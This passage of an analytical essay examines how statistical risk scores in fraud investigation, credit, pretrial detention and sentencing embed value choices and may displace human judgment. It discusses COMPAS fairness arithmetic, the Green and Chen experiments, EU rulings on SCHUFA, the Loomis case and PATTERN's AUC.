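Fraud investigators face borderline cases too. Suppose that 30 of the 100 past cases were clear frauds, and that in another 14 the claimant failed to report a change and nobody could tell whether the omission was deliberate. The model learns a rate of 0.30 if investigators record those 14 as honest mistakes, and 0.44 if they record them as fraud. Either rate would be calibrated against the records that produced it. A caseworker who sees 0.44 can apply any cost ratio, but she can't correct for how investigators recorded the 14 cases unless somebody tells her about them.

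Jeffrey's reply therefore holds for part of the process. A model that outputs only a calibrated probability needs no bands, and the people who use it can set the threshold and decide how serious each kind of error is. His reply does not cover the choice of target, recorded labels or permitted inputs, because someone must make those choices before the model can produce a probability.

A defender of the model could answer that choosing a target is like choosing a research topic. Rudner himself thought that scientists' choice of problems was a weak argument for the claim that science contains values. The defender would be right that, once the target is chosen, how likely an investigator is to record fraud is a matter of fact. But the office uses that likelihood to decide whose home to visit, and staff would visit different homes if the model predicted underpayments instead, so the person who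 chose the target has influenced the decision.

Most tools do not follow Jeffrey's advice, since they give judges risk bands. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was faulty, but defends his conclusion by examining how advisers have to report their results. A developer who must label every defendant low, medium or high risk cannot simply report a probability. If she is unsure whether someone is medium or high risk, she has to consider which mistake would be worse.

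### How both sides could be right about COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk, and Black defendants who did reoffend were only about half as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that about the same share of people rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

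Chouldechova showed that these findings are compatible and that one largely explains the other. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it does flag.

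For every group and every threshold,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting people. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N reoffenders. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend.

Northpointe's measure requires the positive predictive value to be the same in both groups, and ProPublica's requires the same false positive and false negative rates. If the groups' base rates differ, a tool cannot meet both requirements, except in special cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

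| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. If the developer cut Group A's false positive rate to 10% and kept the PPV at 60%, the tool would wrongly flag 50 people, correctly flag 75, and miss the other 425 of the group's 500 reoffenders.

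The COMPAS data follow this pattern. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 of the records ProPublica had released on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk", 4 out of 10, was too low and preferred 7, but large differences in error rates remained at 7. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the PPV the same, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova notes that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores without any cut-off, so the conflict also applies to tools that report only probabilities.

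Arithmetic cannot settle which measure to prefer. A judge has reason to want a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk. The choice also depends heavily on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova shows that where they get harsher penalties, the group with the higher base rate will generally be treated more harshly on average, among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders. But some courts use scores to decide who gets help, and a person wrongly rated high-risk may then benefit. Partly for this reason, Mayson would like criminal justice to respond to risk with support wherever it can.

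Both sides also relied on recorded reoffending. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from the other, every percentage in the dispute could be misleading.

Narayanan, who worked on algorithmic fairness for years, now thinks the debate focused too much on such comparisons. He asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Courts would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not yet committed, and many legal scholars object to that regardless of who the defendant is. He thinks fairness measures can help diagnose problems in the wider system but should not be targets for developers.

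### Does building a model hide the choices or expose them?

Wang and colleagues think the problems are serious enough to justify a presumption against predictive optimization, their term for machine learning that predicts an individual's future so that someone can base a decision on the prediction. They argue that it appeals to people partly because it seems to take politics out of policy. Officials have to defend eligibility rules they write by hand, but a rule that an algorithm found by maximising accuracy looks like a fact about the world.

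Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to using predictive tools to make decisions about people. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may differ from the real goal, and the people a tool scores may differ from those in its training data. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. Groups with different base rates suffer different errors, a proper appeals process would use up much of the money saved, and people learn to game whatever the tool measures. Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for every objection in each of their eight cases. They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers and agencies should have to justify a tool before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

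Much of that evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar tools, in part because companies disclose so little. Most of the objections would apply even if everyone agreed about values, since a model trained on the wrong population is a poor model regardless. But the objections about targets and unequal errors support the premise that scores contain contested value judgments. Wang and colleagues concede that formal models make discrimination easier to see. ProPublica could calculate a false positive rate for COMPAS more readily than anyone could have for judges' private hunches.

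Coyle and Weller (2020) argue in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* that a machine learning system needs an explicit objective, and that having to state one may expose trade-offs that had been implicit. Coyle, an economist, gives the example of emergency business loans in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. A government can set criteria for these loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or get its money back. To automate the decision, it has to choose one aim or give each a weight.

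Coyle describes how this went wrong with British school grades in 2020. The pandemic had prevented exams, so the government used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The algorithm gave most weight to matching each school's past results, which marked down the best pupils at schools that usually did badly. Small classes were exempt, which mostly helped private schools. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not said so publicly beforehand. Coyle suggests that if it had, statisticians might have warned it about the consequences. The government went back to the teachers' predictions after several days of protest.

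Building the algorithm forced somebody to put consistency with past results above fairness to individual pupils, and the pupils found out when their grades arrived. Coyle and Weller are therefore right that a model requires a definite aim, but the developer can choose one without telling the public. Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, distinguishes retrospective from prospective transparency about values, and argues that transparency has limits as a way of handling them. An explanation before the algorithm ran would have been much more useful to the pupils than one afterwards.

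Openness can also make political compromise harder. Coyle points out that vague aims help people with different goals to reach a compromise. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. Similarly, councillors who want to punish fraud and those who want to correct mistakes in both directions could all vote for "better checks on benefit claims". But a developer cannot train a model on that phrase and needs a specific target. If the council chooses the target, its members will have to argue about what the checks are for, and the agreement may collapse. If it leaves the choice to the developer, the agreement may last only because the councillors never learn whose aim the target serves.

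## Whether a number displaces the judgment it should inform

A caseworker who sees "fraud risk 0.37" can still ask whether the claimant should have to put up with a home visit, no matter who chose what the score predicts. Displacement happens when she or her office stops asking because the number seems to settle the matter. Laundering means presenting a value judgment as a technical finding. Either can happen without the other. A caseworker may recognise the value judgment behind a laundered score and decide for herself whether the visit is justified. Staff may also stop considering that question even if the supplier prints "this score does not tell you whether to investigate" on every screen.

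### What displacement is not

Automation bias is easy to mistake for displacement. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova describe it as following a machine's recommendation despite available information that the recommendation is wrong. People may act on a mistaken alert, or miss a case because the machine raised none. Suppose the software confuses a claimant with her sister and gives her a score of 0.90. A caseworker who has both birth dates and sends investigators anyway is showing automation bias.

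A score can displace judgment even when it is accurate. The 0.37 could be perfectly calibrated, and a caseworker could still order a visit "because the system flagged her" without considering whether the money at stake justifies the distress. A more accurate model would do less harm through automation bias, but it could make displacement worse, because staff would have better reason to trust the number and might then rely on it for value judgments too.

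Open delegation can also look like displacement from the outside. A caseworker who applies a cut-off of 0.35 that the city council openly debated and adopted makes no judgment herself, but the councillors have made one. She would behave in exactly the same way if 0.35 were the software's default setting and nobody at the office had ever discussed it, but then the number would have displaced a judgment.

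### Tribe's palm print

Laurence Tribe's worry that numbers crowd out whatever resists them arose from a dispute about evidence in trials. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, was replying to Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who wanted expert witnesses to help jurors use Bayes' theorem, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. In their example, somebody has stabbed a woman, and a palm print on the knife resembles her boyfriend's. One person in 1,000 has such a print. A juror who had put the chance that the boyfriend used the knife at 25% should now put it at

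0.25 / (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 0.997.

Tribe pointed out that this calculation leaves things out. A murderer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, and somebody might have framed the boyfriend. If each of these possibilities has a 10% chance, a matching print would turn up about 90% of the time if he were guilty and about 10.1% of the time if he were innocent. The answer falls to

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 0.75.

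Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had missed the possibility of a frame-up because it was awkward to fit into their formula. He called this the dwarfing of soft variables and summed up the attitude behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He expected jurors to neglect intention in the same way. Murder depends partly on the killer's state of mind, but the formula concerns only who used the knife, and Tribe thought jurors' eyes would soon return to "that imposing number on the board".

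Tribe did not test this on jurors, and one oversight by two scholars is weak evidence. Whether someone framed the boyfriend is a question of fact, so the example shows at most that numbers can lead people to overlook awkward facts. Tribe acknowledged in a footnote that a professional body with enough skill and time might overcome the tendency. Judges and caseworkers who see scores every week might be such a body.

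### Separating the estimate from the weight

If judges detain more people after a court starts showing them a risk score, they may have come to think defendants are riskier, or they may estimate risk as before but give it more weight against a defendant's liberty. Only a change in weight would suggest that the score has displaced their judgment, and detention figures alone cannot show which change occurred.

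Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate them. They recruited 2,140 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial. The others considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes, who are also more likely to default. Participants read short profiles based on real defendants or borrowers, and half also saw a risk score, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no advice about what to do.

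Asking the same person for a risk estimate and a decision would have made everybody think about risk, whether or not they saw a score. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of the participants estimate risk, with a bonus for accuracy, and the rest make decisions. They used the average estimate for each profile as a stand-in for the risk that the deciders perceived, keeping estimates made with and without the score separate. Then they fitted a model of this form:

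log odds of detention or rejection = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × (risk × shown).

Here "risk" is the perceived risk, and "shown" is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they did not. If the score affected only people's estimates of risk, c and d would both be zero. A positive c means the score makes people more cautious at every level of risk, and a positive d means they react more strongly as risk rises.

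The scores improved people's estimates. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. But the scores also changed how people weighed risk. Each 10-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without a score and by 2.39 with one. Defendants with a perceived risk of 30% became less likely to be detained, and those with a perceived risk of 60% became more likely. In the loan setting, participants became more cautious at all levels of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without a score and an 18.8% chance with one.

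Green and Chen then simulated decisions about more than 4,000 people to isolate the effect of the changed weighing. If the score had only improved estimates, loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the changed weighing they were 23.2%, so government aid was 8.3 percentage points lower than with better estimates alone. In the pretrial setting, the changed weighing reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Whether someone welcomes that change may therefore depend on whether they care more about reducing detention or about racial equality.

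The participants do not seem to have noticed any of this, since those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. This looks like a mild form of displacement, in which people's priorities shift without their deciding to change them. Participants still weighed other things, so it is not the extreme form.

The loan result could have another explanation. Participants put the average risk of default at 38.5% without the score and 24.3% with it, yet they rejected nearly the same share of loans (22.1% without it and 23.1% with it). Perhaps they mostly used the score to decide which percentage to attach to a feeling they already had. They would still reject an applicant who seemed "fairly risky" as often as before, but in the model that rejection would now be paired with a lower perceived risk and so would count as extra caution. This explanation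 works less well for the pretrial result, where average estimates fell by less than two points.

The participants were also lay people judging written profiles online, and their answers didn't send anyone to jail or deny anyone a loan. Green and Chen call this their main limitation. They note that judges share many of lay people's biases, but that professional identity and a desire for autonomy may affect how experts respond to a score.

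### The same score, two defendants

Real judges took part in an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. Each of 340 judges with sentencing experience read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. The file either included a risk assessment or left it out. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the resulting probabilities of a jail or prison sentence:

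| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without a risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With a risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same risk information made judges harsher towards the labourer and more lenient towards the technician. Skeem and her colleagues think this happened because poverty can make someone seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. In a survey they cite, eight in ten judges said that both blame and risk should count in sentencing. The risk assessment may have drawn judges' attention to future crime, so that they treated poverty as a sign of risk instead of a reason for leniency.

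If so, the result is close to what Tribe feared, because the consideration with a number attached gained weight relative to blame, which had none. But the experiment recorded only the judges' sentences. Judges may have taken the same score to mean that the labourer was more dangerous, in which case their estimates of risk would have changed rather than their values. Green and Chen raise this objection to earlier experiments of this kind. Skeem and her colleagues also chose a borderline case to give judges as much freedom as possible, and they expect weaker effects in a real courtroom, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

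Averaged across the two defendants, the probability of a jail or prison sentence was about 53% with or without the assessment. A study that compared only overall rates would have found that the score made no difference.

### When officials discount the score

Evidence from working courts gives much less support to the idea that scores displace judges' own judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal justice and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools' recommendations, and the review found no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

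The best-designed study in the review is a randomised trial of a pretrial tool in 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them about 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. In one laboratory experiment the review describes, lay participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a machine's advice.

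Some scores do not displace judgment because they barely enter the decision. Pennsylvania spent a decade developing a sentencing tool that its legislature ordered in 2010, and the state sentencing commission's initial analysis found no effect on sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes this to differences between counties in their use of pre-sentence reports, changes the commission made after years of resistance, and problems in getting the information to judges.

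Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a technical fault caused it to display wrong scores for some families. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores overall, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Workers could also draw on the call and the family's records. They showed a slight automation bias in the highest-risk cases, which they could close only with a supervisor's approval.

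These findings are evidence against the claim that officials simply obey numbers. They are weaker evidence on whether scores displace judgment, because most of them measure whether people follow a score or how many errors result. An Allegheny worker who spots a wrong score is still thinking about the facts, but catching the error does not show how she weighs a child's safety against the intrusion of an investigation. A judge could reject many recommendations and still give risk more weight overall than before the tool was introduced. To detect such a shift, researchers would have to repeat Green and Chen's comparison with working judges or caseworkers, ideally on real cases.

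The experiments described here used statistical scores, and a chatbot's advice could work differently. A caseworker who sees only a score of 0.37 still has to decide whether a visit is proportionate. A chatbot may also explain why the visit is proportionate, leaving her no obvious judgment to make. But the stated reasons also give her something to disagree with. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

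### When a score counts as the decision

A court can ask how often a bank refuses people with low scores, since nobody can directly observe whether a bank clerk has stopped exercising judgment. A court took this approach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to meet their payments. A bank had turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it, the agency told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

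Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans, in principle, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. People subject to such decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the bank could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

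The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). It ruled that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. The agency may produce such a score only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

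The ruling makes it harder to defend a score by saying that a person makes the final decision. It does not establish that the score displaced the judgment of bank staff, because the Court did not examine how they reason. The ruling would also apply to a bank whose directors had deliberately delegated the decision by openly adopting a minimum score. It would probably not apply to an official who often overrides scores but has come to give risk more weight, as Green and Chen's participants did.

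Later disputes have mostly been about how to prove that a client relies on the score. In January 2025 a regional court in Nuremberg held that merely calculating a score and passing it on is not an automated decision, and that courts must examine how the recipient used it (LG Nürnberg-Fürth, *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar*, 2025). Three months later, a court in Bayreuth presumed that a client who pays for a score relies on it decisively, unless someone proves otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). This presumption helps consumers because a rejected borrower can rarely see what happened inside the bank. In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without consent, according to datenschutz notizen's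 *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* describes how the EU court confirmed its position in a later case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose score a mobile phone company had used. In November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred OQ's case, ruled that SCHUFA must explain the particular factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. From that explanation, the consumer could learn how SCHUFA calculated her score, but not why a lender considers it too low, which depends on how much risk the lender is willing to take.

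The law may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticises a European Commission proposal to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. That negotiating draft did not bind the final legislation.

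## Courts: risk scores and language models

A 19-year-old and a 45-year-old plead guilty to the same theft, and neither has much of a record. The 19-year-old is statistically more likely to offend again, so almost any risk tool will give him the higher score. Many judges would still give him the lighter sentence, because they think someone so young is less to blame. Whether his age justifies a longer or shorter sentence depends on whether sentences exist to prevent crime or to give people what they deserve.

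Researchers can use this conflict to look for signs that risk has displaced blame in working judges' decisions, whereas Green and Chen had to study how lay people weigh risk. If judges had stopped thinking about blame, they would sentence young defendants as harshly as the scores imply.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Each score came with a recommendation, but judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but it detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

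In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether judges paid attention to the scores by comparing nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off, for whom the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, with those just above it. The two groups were otherwise nearly alike, so a difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

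Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the whole policy by comparing defendants eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after courts began using the scores. Nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison about as often as before, but high scorers received longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones. If the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, this change in sentencing should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

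Part of the explanation was leniency towards the young. Relative to older defendants, the policy raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12%. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%.

These figures are strong evidence against full displacement. Judges departed from the recommendations in a consistent direction, which matches a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency. But incarceration of young defendants still rose by about a quarter as much as it would have under full compliance. Virginia had introduced the scores to divert low-risk offenders, not to make judges harsher on the young, so partial displacement may have occurred.

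Judges may also have had factual reasons for their leniency. A judge might expect a teenager to grow out of crime, or fear that prison would make him worse, without having any particular view about blame. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives using sentencing records. Reoffending is also hard to predict, so judges' values cannot fully explain why crime did not fall. Even a tool that Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it could sort many defendants by risk.

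The judicial discretion that protected young people did not protect everyone equally. The researchers found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities in sentencing statewide, but disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. This was partly because judges in those courts were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

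The tool could only recommend allowing longer sentences for sex offenders, yet their sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because a judge could point to it if the defendant reoffended. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

### Citing the score when it helps

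The sociologist Sino Esthappan found judges also using scores to shield themselves from blame in pretrial hearings. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts in the United States and 50 hours of observed hearings in one of those courts. The hearings usually lasted about five minutes. Judges said they feared that someone they had released would hurt somebody and end up on the news, but nobody seemed to hold them accountable for detaining someone who posed little risk.

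Most of the hearings began with the judge announcing that the day's decisions "are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". In practice, the judges' own views of the charges often mattered more. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described dismissing a high score, produced by a long criminal history, for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. Esthappan later watched her dismiss a low score and detain a defendant whose gun had a high-capacity magazine. When judges departed from a score, they typically said they were doing so "despite" the score and added a brief moral assessment. When a score suited them politically, they cited it to support their decision.

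A judge can use a risk score to present a value judgment as a technical finding without deferring to the score. Suppose she decides to detain a man because the charge appals her, notices that his score is high, and says that the assessment guided her. The score has not replaced her judgment, because she would have set it aside if it had been low. A researcher who counted how often judges agree with scores would still record her as following the tool.

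Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that this made them harsher. One judge admitted citing a score to justify releasing someone whom a victim wanted locked up, and the 62-year-old also benefited from a judge's selectivity. Another judge found scores most useful when he had no time to read the file, which sounds more like real deference to the score. Esthappan acknowledges that judges' own accounts cannot show how these practices affected who went to jail.

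### Warnings about accuracy

In July 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to prevent misuse of risk scores by requiring that judges be told what the scores cannot do. The case concerned Eric Loomis, who prosecutors said had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

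Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to due process. The company that makes COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had calculated his scores. He also objected that the scores described groups instead of him, and that they took his gender into account. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the court as Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected the appeal but required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry these cautions:

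- The company does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
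- The developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The first four cautions are mainly about how far a judge can trust the prediction. The court expected better data to make some of them unnecessary. Suppose researchers published the formula, validated it in Wisconsin and removed every racial disparity in its errors. A judge would then have good reason to trust the 19-year-old's high score, but she would still not know whether his likely future crimes justify a longer sentence for the theft he committed.

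The report must also list limits on how judges may use the scores, and these do concern values. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat it as the determining factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision. Bradley explained that COMPAS addresses treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, whereas sentences also serve purposes such as retribution and deterrence. The opinion quotes scholars who say risk should not be used to give offenders longer sentences than they morally deserve. A judge who took this seriously would have to consider what the offender deserves separately from the score.

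These limits are hard to apply, though. A judge may treat the score as one factor in deciding whether a defendant can live safely in the community, but may not use it to decide whether he goes to prison. In many cases, the answer to the first question decides the second. The trial judge in Loomis's case cited the risk assessment in ruling out probation, but the Supreme Court accepted the judge's assurance that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. If that assurance was wrong, the score helped send Loomis to prison; otherwise, it only made the sentence sound better founded.

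The court's treatment of gender shows how a question about accuracy can replace one about values. Loomis argued that even an accurate generalisation about men may be an unconstitutional reason to treat one man differently. The court replied that including gender makes the scores more accurate, and that this benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim, so it did not have to rule on one. But someone could accept that men reoffend more often and still think it unfair to hold that against a particular man.

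### PATTERN and its accuracy figure

The US Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to estimate whether federal prisoners will reoffend after release. The First Step Act of 2018 required the government to create such a tool and review it every year. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested it on 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. It concluded that PATTERN "remains a strong and valid predictor", and reported AUC values between 0.745 and 0.776.

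AUC, also called AUROC, is here the chance that someone who reoffended had a higher score than someone who did not. Suppose three people with scores of 60, 45 and 30 were rearrested after release, and three with scores of 50, 20 and 5 were not. Matching each person in the first group with each person in the second gives nine pairs. The rearrested person has the higher score in seven, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

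This calculation does not use a threshold. Three of the six people are "higher risk" if that category starts at 40, four if it starts at 25, and one if it starts at 55. The AUC is 0.78 in every case. The people who set PATTERN's thresholds therefore cannot use its AUC to justify them.

These thresholds affect when people leave prison. The tool for men's general reoffending classes scores from 6 to 39 as low risk and 40 to 54 as medium. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes or activities, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five. Suppose two men with low scores for violence each complete 360 days of programmes. If one scores 39 for general reoffending and the other 40, the first can earn 180 days of credit and the second 120.

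Officials have moved these thresholds, which does not affect the AUC of the underlying scores. The attorney general changed the cut-offs for general reoffending in April 2022, and the National Institute of Justice says an adjustment to the cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department prioritized prisoners whom PATTERN rated as minimum risk for home confinement. Gerchick, Buskey and colleagues, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on prisoners' rights, say the department reportedly changed the threshold for that category in secret, so that far fewer people qualified. They argue that any such threshold contains a judgment about the value of freedom and the harm of incarceration.

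AUC also does not show how often a high-risk label is right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates that, for a tool with an AUC of about 0.70, about 70% of the people flagged will reoffend if half the population does. That share falls to about 25% if 10% of the population reoffends, and to about 10% if 3% does. This matters for PATTERN because 18.9% of the men in the 2019 group were rearrested for violence within three years, compared with 5.5% of the women. Even if the tool ranked both sexes equally well, a high-risk label for violence could be wrong much more often for women.

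Courts and prisons can therefore cite a good AUC for claims it does not justify. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) notes that AUC is suitable only when the goal is to rank people correctly. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) argues that relying on AUC hides choices that belong to policymakers "behind the veil of mathematical rigor". The subtitle of *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), "AUC Is Not the Problem", states the opposing view.

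That view is partly right, since no single figure can show whether a threshold is fair. But some figures show that somebody chose one. For example, calculating the share of high-risk labels that are correct requires first stating where "high risk" begins. The National Institute of Justice's review also gives reoffending rates for each risk level, and reports that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. Readers who go beyond the headline can find evidence of a value conflict there, but that evidence cannot establish how many days of freedom a person should lose for a given level of risk.

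The choice of outcome raises a similar problem. General reoffending includes any return to federal custody and any new arrest, except for traffic offences other than drunk driving. The Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether it could count convictions instead. Counting convictions might reduce the racial differences in the tool's errors, but it would also leave out crimes that didn't lead to a conviction.

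### Does scoring change what punishment is for?

The philosopher Dasha Pruss argues in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that risk tools change how people reason about the law, even if nobody can find a bias in the scores. Pruss calls this domain distortion and thinks it is a deeper problem that the usual debate about biased scores misses.

Legal formalism is the view that legal rules have a fixed meaning and that a judge who applies them correctly to the facts will reach the one right answer. Many legal scholars reject this view because circumstances change after a law is written, and judges have to interpret the law in the new circumstances. Pruss argues that a risk tool intended to remove discretion presupposes formalism, since it gives the same recommendation for the same inputs no matter how the world has changed.

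Pruss also argues that using risk tools in sentencing commits a court to the view that punishment exists to control crime, even if no legislature or judge has openly adopted it. Courts normally decide guilt first and the sentence afterwards, but a risk tool brings possible future guilt into the sentence for a past crime. Many tools also use facts such as employment, education and family relationships, which may predict crime but have little to do with how much blame someone deserves.

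One objection is that the United States had mechanical sentencing long before it had risk algorithms. The federal guidelines that followed a 1984 law include a 258-box table that sets the severity of a sentence partly by criminal history. Pruss replies that those guidelines apply only to sentencing and do not predict future guilt. The commission that wrote them also considered whether punishment should reflect what offenders deserve or aim to prevent crime. It allowed criminal history to count but excluded characteristics such as age because they had little moral significance, even if they helped to predict reoffending.

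Sentencing can therefore treat age in at least three ways. The federal commission left it out, Virginia's risk tool counted youth against defendants, and Virginia's judges often counted it in their favour. Anyone who includes age in a tool has to decide how it should count, and Pruss is right that a more accurate prediction would not justify that choice.

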